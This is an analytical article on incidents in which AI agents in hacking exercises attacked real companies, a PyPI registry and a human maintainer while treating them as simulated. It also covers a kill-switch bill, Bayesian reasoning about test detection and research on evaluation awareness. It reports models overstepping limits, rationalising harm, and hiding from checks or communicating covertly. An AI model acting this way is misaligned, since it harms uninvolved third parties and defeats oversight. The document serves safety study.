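The operator's note was an instruction, so the model may simply have obeyed it without changing its assessment of whether the attack had been allowed. The banner appeared to come from the company, which had no authority over the agent, so its effect is better evidence that the model's behavior depends on whether it has permission.

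Both cues amounted to an explicit refusal, and the agent saw nothing like that in the original incident. Few companies post notices telling intruders to stay out. Opus 4.7 treated the lack of an objection here as permission, whereas human testers wait for the owner's consent.

Recognising that a company is real does not reliably make a model hold back. Anthropic gave nine models, including Opus 4.7, the transcript up to the point where Opus 4.7 found the company, and let each take one turn. When asked, nearly all of them acknowledged almost every time that the system was real. But the share of replays in which the model held back ranged from about 17 per cent for Opus 4.7 to about 82 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 just under half. Most of these models were continuing a transcript they had not written, so the rates may differ in their own runs.

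### The agent that took everything for part of the exercise

Opus 4.7 took a real company for a willing participant, but the early Opus 4.6 model mostly thought it was attacking machines that the organisers had built. When Anthropic asked about its targets, it gave that answer 79 per cent of the time. Otherwise it said they were real systems taking part in the exercise, and it never said they belonged to an unrelated third party. When asked whether it had authorisation, it always said yes, giving as its reason that it was taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise.

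At action 904, the agent wrote that the machines it had found were probably not part of its challenge and could be random machines in the cloud. It raised this possibility in only 1 per cent of its written thoughts, all around the same point in the run. About 370 actions later, it noticed that a group of machines had all started at the same time and took this as a sign that someone had just set them up for the exercise.

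It never wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Like Opus 4.7, it assumed that being in an exercise gave it permission to attack what it could reach. An agent that assumes this can attack a stranger without thinking it is in a simulation. Anthropic has examined this incident less thoroughly than the others. It is also less worried about this one, largely because the agent repeatedly tried to give up.

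### Whether an unintended break-in is still an attack

OpenAI and Anthropic had approved the tests that led to these break-ins, and there is no sign that anyone at either company wanted to harm the victims. The break-ins were still attacks, because a company can authorise attacks only on systems it controls or whose owners have agreed. Anthropic's approval of an exercise could not cover a stranger's database, just as Coalfire's contract with the Iowa courts could not cover a private house.

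Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes the OpenAI case as an "automated attack" that took place "during internal testing". The two descriptions are compatible, because the attack on Hugging Face arose from the testing.

While an intrusion is under way, its origin makes little difference to the victim. Hugging Face had locked the agents out and announced the break-in before OpenAI identified its models as the source. In a covert penetration test, some of the target's managers know about the test and can call off the response. Nobody at Hugging Face was in that position, and its staff would have been reckless to assume that the intruders meant no harm.

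A victim can also suffer harm without noticing an attack. When Anthropic published its first account, it had made contact with two of the three organisations then known to be affected, and neither had detected the activity. The intruder's motive matters more once the victim learns of the intrusion. If a company learns that an agent was only looking for the answer to an exercise, it has less reason to fear that someone will sell its data, but it still has to find out what the agent took or changed.

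The law on computer misuse separates authorisation from intent. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the person gaining it is not entitled to control access and has no consent from anyone who is. To commit the basic offence, the person must also intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Neither offence requires a wish to do harm, so someone who breaks in out of curiosity can be guilty.

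These laws were written for people, and a court can't convict an AI agent. Prosecutors would have to pursue the agent's operators, who may not have intended the access or known about it. Anthropic's staff did not know that the exercise was connected to the internet, so it would be hard to show that any of them had the necessary intent. OpenAI's staff had more warning. They knew by late June that agents were misusing an internal service to communicate, but that is not the same as knowing that agents would break into another company. In either case, there could be unauthorised access without anyone committing a crime, although a victim might still have a civil claim for carelessness.

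A person who did what Opus 4.7 did might have a defence in Britain if a court accepted that he honestly believed the company had agreed to take part. Even if that belief cleared him of the charge, the access would still have been unauthorised.

### The exemption for tests in the AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give much more weight to whether an incident happened during a test. The bill, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and to report any "covered incident" to the federal government within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

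The draft dated 13 July defines a covered incident as any of four things happening "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses):

- The AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
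- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This definition repeats the exemption for testing.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, a repeat of the Hugging Face incident would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency powers, and the bill's text supports that reading. The duty to report depends on the same definition, so the exemption would apply to that duty too.

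On the other hand, the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's environment was clearly not under control once its agents had got out. But the draft treats red-teaming as one kind of structured testing, so a test without a controlled environment could still count as "other structured testing", a term the draft doesn't define. A court might instead decide that an attack on another company is not part of a test, even if it began during one.

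Even without the exemption, the bill might not cover all the incidents. None of the disclosures describes deaths or damage near the thresholds. Anthropic says its models never tried to do anything except solve their exercises, so it could argue that they had no unintended goal. The rule on concealment fits OpenAI's agents better, because they looked for ways to hide how they had obtained their flags from a check that did not exist.

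Some exemption from reporting makes sense for testing. Red-teamers try to get models to resist shutdown or hide what they can do, and a duty to report every success might discourage them from running these tests. An exemption limited to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment would avoid that problem without covering break-ins at other companies.

The drafters can't have had the Hugging Face incident in mind, because the draft predates both companies' disclosures (Virtualization Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced*, 2026). By the time the U.S. House of Representatives received the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, its sponsors were citing the incident as an example of the risks it addresses. On 6 August, Rep. Ted Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill that year because advanced models were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other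 companies" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Nobody had authorised those hacks, but companies probably wouldn't have to report them under the July draft.

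## The problem of inferring from inside whether a task is a test

An agent has to judge whether a task is a test while it is working, from its instructions and whatever its tools return, whereas lawmakers and courts can work this out afterwards from records. The agent's confidence should depend on how strong its evidence is and on how common real targets are.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds. If the odds that a target is real are 1 to 4, there is one chance that it is real for every four that it is simulated, which is a probability of 1/5. The rule is:

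odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the target is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the target is simulated. The calculation leaves out authorisation by assuming that any real target belongs to someone who has not agreed to take part.

In Anthropic's first review, six runs out of 141,006 had broken into real systems. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an agent therefore starts with odds of about 1 to 23,500 that its target is real. It then sees something that is 1,000 times more likely if the target is real. The odds rise to about 1 to 23.5, a probability of about 4 per cent, so even this very strong evidence leaves the agent thinking that the target is almost certainly simulated. To reach 50 per cent, it would need evidence that is 23,500 times more likely if the target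 is real.

The answer depends heavily on the starting odds, and there is more than one reasonable way to choose them. Anthropic had seven such runs among the 481 million transcripts of its later search, or about 1 in 69 million. Starting from those odds, the same evidence would leave only about a 1 in 69,000 chance that the target is real. But in AISI's tests, all 122 runs had a working internet connection, so an agent that came across a public website should have started by assuming it was real.

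Counting whole runs is also a problem because most of the 141,006 runs presumably never led the agent to an unexpected live server. Real targets are far more common among the runs that did. An agent that has found such a server can allow for this in its starting odds or treat the discovery as evidence, but doing both would count the discovery twice.

Agents don't have these statistics, so in practice their initial assumption comes from training. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, which may bias its models towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure. That conclusion is usually correct during training, but a model that has learned it well will be overconfident on the rare occasion when a test environment is connected to the internet.

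Several weak clues can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. If each of five independent clues is four times more likely when the target is real, all five together are about 1,000 times more likely. Clues about whether a network is real are seldom independent, because a tester who has built one convincing detail has usually built others. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 simulated exercises contains a perfect replica of the internet. Every realistic detail the agent could find would also appear in that replica, so all the details together can never be more than 1,000 times more likely when the target is real. If the agent starts with odds of 1 to 23,500 that the target is real, no number of such details can raise the probability above about 4 per cent.

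It can escape this trap by assessing how plausible the replica is. A working copy of the whole internet would be so hard to build that 1 in 1,000 is far too high an estimate. One of Anthropic's models nevertheless concluded it was inside one.

### Why a 4 per cent chance can be enough to stop

How likely the target is to be real does not settle what the agent should do, because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose that capturing the flag is worth 1 unit, stopping is worth nothing, and attacking a real company by mistake costs 100 units. If *p* is the probability that the target is real, the expected value of going ahead is:

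(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 100 = 1 − 101*p*

This is positive only if *p* is below 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. At 4 per cent it is about −3, so the agent should stop even though it is 96 per cent sure that the target is simulated, just as someone on a shooting range should not fire if they are only 96 per cent sure that the figure in front of the target is a dummy.

The threshold falls as the harm a mistake would do rises. The last column of this table gives the likelihood ratio at which the agent should stop if it starts from odds of 1 to 23,500.

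| Cost of attacking a real target, in flags | Stop if the chance that it is real exceeds | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 23,500 |
| 10 | 9% | 2,350 |
| 100 | 1% | 235 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 23.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 2.35 |

The harm depends on the action as well as the target. Reading a company's public web page does almost no harm, while deleting a customer's account could do a lot. An agent could therefore be right to look at a system and wrong to delete anything from it, even if its belief about the system stays the same.

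An agent can also be too cautious. If it abandoned every exercise because any of them might be real, it would give up 23,500 flags to prevent one attack, and its testers would learn nothing about what it could do. Finding out is often better than either stopping or going ahead. If asking someone always produces the right answer and loses the agent a tenth of a flag, then at a 4 per cent chance that the exercise is real, asking is worth about 0.86 flags, compared with 0 for stopping and −3 for going ahead.

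All of this assumes that the agent's objective includes the harm to the company. If it doesn't, a mistake doesn't count against attacking, and no evidence about the target will change the agent's choice. When Anthropic paused the record of the PyPI incident and asked Claude Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, the model answered 5 per cent, yet it had been going ahead. At that probability, going ahead makes sense only if a mistaken attack does less harm than 19 flags are worth, which is hard to defend when the attack involves publishing malicious code.

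Anthropic's guidance to its models is closer to the calculation. In Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, Anthropic tells them it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real" (quoted by cheema, 2026, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A model can follow this advice without believing that the consequences are real, or even probably real.

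### Realistic tests leave few clues

Testers try to make simulations hard to recognise, for good reasons. A hacking test needs realistic defences to measure skill. In a test of how a model behaves, recognition itself can distort the result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that recognises the test may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. In both cases, the result is a poor guide to what the model would do elsewhere.

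An agent would need those same signs to recognise a real system. Suppose that 99 per cent of real websites have a valid security certificate and only 1 per cent of simulated ones do. An agent is then 99 times more likely to find a certificate on a real site than on a simulated one. If testers improve their simulations until 90 per cent have convincing certificates, the ratio falls to 1.1. A certificate is then almost useless as evidence that a site is real, even though real websites have not changed.

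Testers often fail to remove all the signs of a test. Anthropic uses an AI system to build simulated scenarios and play the people in them, and says that these people's messages can read as if an AI wrote them. A model that infers from this that it is in a simulation has reasoned correctly. To compare its own scenarios with ordinary work, AISI collected records of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. More realism can reduce the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable, because many of the risks that AISI tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. A model that knows this has good reason to suspect a test, however convincing the details are.

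Models can also recognise a test because they have read about it. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests that developers filter information about particular tests, training environments and oversight methods out of training text, though Cam says the case for this rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Filtering would make tests harder to game, but it would also hinder an agent that is trying to avoid real targets. If a model recognises 90 per cent of exercises from memory, a real target is ten times as likely as an exercise to be unfamiliar. If filtering cuts its recognition rate to 10 per cent, a real target is only about 1.1 times as likely to be unfamiliar, and the model can conclude almost nothing from unfamiliarity.

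Making a test both realistic and recognisable is hardest when testers want to know how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. Measuring hacking skill does not require hiding the test from the model. Anthropic told the agents in their prompts that they were in a simulation. The agents correctly believed they were taking a test, but they had no reliable way to tell where it ended.

### When the prompt is wrong

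An agent trying to work out whether a task is a test would naturally look at its instructions. In Anthropic's incidents, nobody knew about the faulty configuration, so the prompt would have contained the same statement that there was no internet access whether or not the isolation was working. The agents could learn from the prompt what the testers intended, but it gave them no evidence about whether the isolation had failed (a likelihood ratio of 1).

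Instructions can also be deliberately false. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 real organisations. The attackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate cybersecurity firm, which is much how an honest tester would describe the work.

Honest testers and competent attackers can give the same description of a task, so the description does little to tell them apart. Suppose one attacker asks for help for every 1,000 genuine testers, and all of them say they have permission. After reading that claim, the model should still put the odds that the requester is an attacker at 1 to 1,000. Helping may be justified at those odds if helping an attacker does 100 times as much harm as helping a tester does good, but not if it does 10,000 times as much.

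Deliberate deception is also harder to account for than an accident, because attackers adapt. Badly configured sandboxes don't become more common when models start to trust their prompts, but if models readily help anyone who claims to be a tester, more attackers will make that claim and the odds of 1 to 1,000 will get worse.

### How well models recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". One of the first signs came in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus was searching a long text for a particular sentence. As Li and colleagues recount, it wrote that someone might have put the sentence there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

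In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which were which. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. According to Li and colleagues, the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

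Li and colleagues found two weaknesses in this method. The earlier researchers had chosen five questions partly because they worked well on GPT-4.1, and then put the same five to every model. Li and colleagues instead chose the best questions for each model from a list of 20. With 746 transcripts and 12 models, they obtained scores from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

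The other weakness was that the transcripts of real use came from a mixture of models. Every judge rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Li and colleagues found that this was mainly due to the models' writing style rather than the kinds of task people had given them. The judges were therefore relying partly on a clue unrelated to whether a transcript came from a test.

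The wording of the question also mattered. For two sets of test transcripts based on realistic professional work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive for the task, but did so about nine times in ten when asked about the task's origin. Both answers are defensible, since a test can consist of a practical task. The difference makes it hard to judge from a single score how well the model recognizes tests.

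These scores measure how well models recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own, though this assumes that the model answers honestly. Newer models often consider the question without being asked. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. The share of cases in which it said so had risen from 20 to 80 per cent over its training. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that a later model worked out for itself which test it was taking and obtained the answers.

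The trend continued in the models of autumn 2026. Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model did a lot of reasoning, according to the trade publication Forkast. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of it, according to OpenAI's report on the model, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Anthropic inspected the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during simulated audits and found signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. For three other Claude models, cheema quotes figures of 36, 35 and 32 per cent.

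The 41.1 and 43 per cent figures can't be compared, because the first counts signs of awareness and the second counts only awareness linked to a choice. Counts based on what a model writes may also be too low, because they miss any awareness it doesn't write down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used internal activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

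### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models and found that how well a model detected a test could diverge substantially from how much its behaviour changed. And cheema complains that Anthropic's 43 per cent figure doesn't include an estimate of how large the changes were or whether they were improvements.

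*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they suspected a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured substantially improved its results when the description was correct and substantially worsened them when it was wrong.

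A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding, although it at first seems to contradict it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the prompt of a task on which the model often cheated. The model's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of an earlier version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. The added line described the environment as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", so it revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. The result is tentative and comes from a single task.

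The purpose of a test matters especially in a hacking exercise. An agent that thinks its testers are measuring its skill has a reason to attack whatever it finds, while one that thinks they are measuring its restraint has a reason to stop at the first server it isn't sure it may attack. Both agents believe they are in a test, so this belief alone is not enough to predict what an agent will do.

### Two kinds of mistake

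Mistaking a test for reality may spoil an exercise, but mistaking reality for a test can lead an agent to attack a real company. A model that is excellent at spotting tests may still be prone to the second mistake. For example, a model that always answers "test" recognises every test and never recognises anything real. Mowshowitz expects future Astra models to be "always eval aware" unless OpenAI changes course. If they achieve this by suspecting a test everywhere, they will be less able to recognise a real target than a model that is often unsure.

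Current models often mistake real use for a test, at least when someone asks them to classify a transcript. Li and colleagues had six models judge genuine coding sessions. On average, the judges answered "test" 41 per cent of the time for sessions with Claude models, 53 per cent for GPT models and 60 per cent for Gemini models. The questions mentioned testing, which may have inflated these figures. On some standard benchmarks, three leading models answered "test" more than 83 per cent of the time.

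These figures allow a rough estimate of how informative a model's verdict is, though they come from different sets of questions and judges. Taken at face value, they imply that a model labels about 49 per cent of real transcripts and 17 per cent of test transcripts "real". That verdict is therefore about three times as likely for a real transcript as for a test, which would move the odds in the earlier example from 1 to 23,500 to about 1 to 8,000. If a mistaken attack is as bad as losing 100 flags, the agent should stop only when its evidence is at least 235 times as likely in a real attack as in a test.

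A high AUROC does not solve the problem either. Suppose an agent could judge targets as well as Claude Opus 4.6 ranked transcripts, with an AUROC of 0.89, and its ratings for real and simulated targets followed bell curves of equal width. If it started from odds of 1 to 23,500 that a target was real, and counted attacking a real target as being as bad as losing 100 flags, it would stop for only about 1 per cent of real targets. If it counted the mistake as being as bad as losing 10,000 flags, it would stop for about 65 per cent of them, but would also abandon about 9 per cent of genuine exercises. With a detector this good, the weight the agent gives to harming a stranger affects the stranger more than any likely improvement in detection would.

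A simulated test can't measure the second mistake, because in a simulation "this is a test" is always the right answer. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty with its own recreations of the incidents, in which the models that concluded they were in a simulation were correct. The absence of failures in such tests also doesn't establish that a model will be reliable in other settings, as OpenAI says in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI adds that readers should consider the absence of failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

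Even the benchmarks that include real transcripts only measure whether a model can tell if a whole conversation is a test. Anthropic's agents in 2026 needed to judge each system separately, so they could have been right about the whole conversation and still attacked a stranger's system. To measure how well a model judges individual systems, testers would have to put simulated systems and real ones, with their owners' permission, in the same exercise and count how often the model mistakes either kind for the other. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution.

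## What models believed and did when a test turned out to be real

Two of the agents in Anthropic's incidents worked for hours on the real internet while writing that it was a simulation. In July 2026, Anthropic said that they had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise, because their prompts said they had no internet access. That would make the break-ins honest mistakes. By September, after studying the transcripts further, Anthropic had concluded that the models had read the evidence selectively and had been willing to risk harm to finish their tasks.

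### Finding out what a model believed

Nobody can look up what a model believed at a given moment, so Anthropic's researchers combined four methods. They started by reading the chain of thought that came before each action. This record is incomplete, and it can contain rationalizations that are hard to distinguish from the model's actual reasons.

They also paused the transcripts to ask follow-up questions, as they did with Opus 4.7, but the answers depend on the wording of the questions. A model often responds differently to "What's going on?" than to a pointed question about whether it is connected to the real internet.

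The scope-reminder experiment used resampling, which tests whether a piece of evidence affects the model's behaviour by changing that evidence and measuring how often the model attacks. This method doesn't depend on what the model says about itself. But the edited evidence may look artificial, and in longer replays another Claude model has to make up the responses of the systems the agent contacts. Most of the transcript also stays the same, so the model may misbehave partly because it is continuing a history of misbehaviour.

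The researchers also used interpretability tools, which examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a written description, but the description can contain fabricated details. The template lens measures how closely activations resemble those that usually precede a particular word, such as "probably". Its single-word scores are hard to interpret.

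Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. But both methods rely on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly, which was in doubt here. Resampling is probably the better guide to what would have stopped the model.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the package registry

Mythos 5 reached the real internet about 30 actions into its run. By action 69, its plan was to publish a malicious package on PyPI and wait for the fictional company to install it. Anthropic thinks it plausible that the exercise's designers intended this kind of solution, but isn't sure. Publishing the package took more than 1,300 further actions, including a search for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number the model needed. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security firms checking new software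 for threats. One of those systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database.

The model had considered early on that the environment might be real. At action 81, it wrote that a protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it wrote that publishing malicious code on the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", then decided that the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic's July account, the model gave two reasons: it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, and the systems' clocks showed 2026. The date was a poor reason, since any released model is used after the text it learned from was written.

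Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing fresh copies of the model the results its tools had returned during the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said this only three times, in about 1 per cent of cases. It had described 72 per cent of the results as part of the simulation and did not say whether the other 27 per cent were real or simulated.

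This comparison probably overstates the bias. The copies had to answer a question that the original could ignore, and they had not read a prompt saying that there was no internet access. That prompt gave Mythos 5 good reason to take real systems for simulated ones, but it could still have noticed that they looked unusually realistic, and it rarely did. When the security firms' scanners installed its package, for example, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

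Follow-up questions at different points in the run showed how its answers changed. The researchers asked whether its actions might affect real systems.

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging a real-world effect |
|---|---|
| Shortly after committing to the plan | About 88% |
| Up to about action 170 | About 60% |
| Action 250 | About 15% |
| From there to about action 870 | 5–25% |
| After action 870, including the package's publication | Near zero |
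| After about action 1,690 | About 40%, then about 30% |

The model acknowledged a real effect most readily just after choosing the plan. It did so less readily as signs accumulated that the internet was real, although an impartial observer would have become more convinced. The last two changes in the table followed compactions, in which a summary replaces a long transcript so that the model can keep working. A compaction adds no new information about the outside world, so the model's answer must have depended partly on how the record was worded.

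The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read (27 per cent, compared with 13 per cent otherwise). It was slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action (13 per cent) than after other actions (17 per cent), but that gap is too small to mean much by itself.

When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of cases, it took back the admission and said that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 per cent. In the case where it had put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent at most, without any new evidence. It added, more reasonably, that registering an account was not in itself harmful.

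### Clearer evidence that the internet was real

The resampling experiments tested whether better evidence would have stopped Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model at action 58, while it was still exploring, and at action 67, just before it committed to its plan. Anthropic added cues that the setting was real to some replays, such as details of genuine security certificates, and signs of a simulation to others.

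In replays from action 67, the model wrote that the target might be real about 11 per cent of the time without the realism cues and 88 per cent of the time with them. The cues had no clear effect on its actions. It acted outside the sandbox in about 45 per cent of these replays, whichever evidence it saw, and in 74 to 89 per cent of replays from action 58. In one replay, it wrote that it seemed to be looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

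The researchers then added a line to the output of one of the model's tools, stating bluntly that the host it had reached was live on the public internet and was not part of an exercise. The model never continued with its original way of uploading the package, but in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This is not unreasonable if the exercise includes a simulated registry, but a model that has just mistaken the real internet for a simulation could easily do so again.

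This line worked when the certificates did not, which is odd because it should have been the weaker evidence. A simulation can print a false sentence much more easily than it can produce a genuine certificate. The model may have been responding to how explicitly the evidence raised the issue rather than to how good it was. The line was also harder to explain away, since the model could dismiss a certificate as a realistic detail without contradicting anything it had read.

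The interpretability tools found hints of doubt that the model had not written down. Its chain of thought explicitly described the environment as simulated in 234 places. In 44 of these (19 per cent), the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real. The template lens showed signs of uncertainty at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that described a simulation, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive. How much the 19 per cent means depends on how often the autoencoder produces such descriptions when a model has no doubts.

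The tool also found signs of rationalisation in 4 per cent of the 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. Anthropic points out that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing.

### The research model that tested its surroundings

The internal research model, which Anthropic thinks is about as capable as Mythos 5, considered more seriously whether what it encountered was real. Its target disappeared partway through the exercise because the testers had set that machine to run for only 24 hours. While looking for it, the model found the public internet. It ran tests and spent about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) working out whether this internet was real.

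The model found genuine security certificates, which suggested it was on the real internet, but a well-known public data store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then scanned the systems near its lost target, assumed they belonged to other competitors, and broke into one that actually belonged to an unrelated company.

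Anthropic again showed the evidence to a fresh copy of the research model, which judged 66 per cent of it to be signs of a real system. In its own deliberations, the research model had judged 31 per cent to be signs of a real system, 38 per cent to be signs of a simulation and 24 per cent to be ambiguous, with no verdict on the rest. It was much less one-sided than Mythos 5, although the two models' figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counted only the period when the research model was actively considering the question, which Mythos 5 barely did.

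The model reached this wrong conclusion in 75 per cent of replays of the same deliberation. When the researchers suggested that it had accepted evidence of simulation too easily and explained away the rest, it always conceded at least part of the point, and in 28 per cent of its answers it decided that its environment was real. The question was leading, but Mythos 5 was much less willing to admit bias.

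At action 1,238, the research model recognised the name of a real company, classed it as out of scope and stopped attacking it. Anthropic presented this in July as the behaviour it most wanted to see. But when researchers replayed up to ten actions from that moment, the model backed off only 5.5 per cent of the time.

The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, the chance that it would have stopped would be about 43 per cent after 100 actions and 94 per cent after 500. But if its reasons for carrying on persisted from one action to the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

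The model's view of the company affected its behaviour. When the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, the model never stopped. They also wrote the beginning of its next thought for it. When they wrote that the situation was real, it stopped every time, and when they wrote that the internet was simulated, it never stopped. With a neutral opening, it stopped in 14 per cent of replays. Mythos 5 showed no comparable change in behaviour when realism cues led it to write that its target might be real, though that is a weaker claim than the one the researchers gave the research model.

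When asked whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real, the research model answered no 225 times out of 300. In 210 of those 225 cases, it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plans. This was consistent if it believed what it said about the target. But it could meet its own condition for attacking just by reaching the convenient conclusion that the target was simulated. It did give up when offered an easy way out.

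### What Mythos 5 thought of the British maintainer

During the British tests, Mythos 5 had called the people it deceived "personas". To find out why, Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code to the open-source project. They rewrote the summary the model worked from, removing words such as "persona" and "sim" and adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

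With about four additions, more than half of the model's answers described an attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person. But the model still attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

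This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding that one plain statement ended the original plan, because the timing was different. Anthropic intervened before Mythos 5 had committed to a course of action, and the model read the statement immediately before acting. In the British replays, the model had already prepared its attack, and the information about the maintainer was in a long summary that also contained conflicting material. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", which would make a statement less effective in those conditions.

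Of the seven models compared, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, and Mythos 5 attacked most consistently. The six models that attacked often did so in situations where they said that attacking would harm a real person. This result depends partly on which question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between what they said and what they did.

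The researchers also listed 15 kinds of argument they judged plainly invalid. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so its maintainer must be an AI or a plant, but many human programmers keep such a file. Others were circular, such as the argument that the exercise had to have a solution and this was the only route left, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. Occasionally a model took agreement among independent sources as a sign of an especially good simulation, although it should count as evidence that the situation was real.

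Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably driven by the aim of completing the task. This inference is reasonable, but the maintainer really was human, so a model that concluded this had good arguments available and less need for bad ones.

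In a larger evaluation, the institute ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. It also examined the reasons models gave when they didn't try.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
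| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

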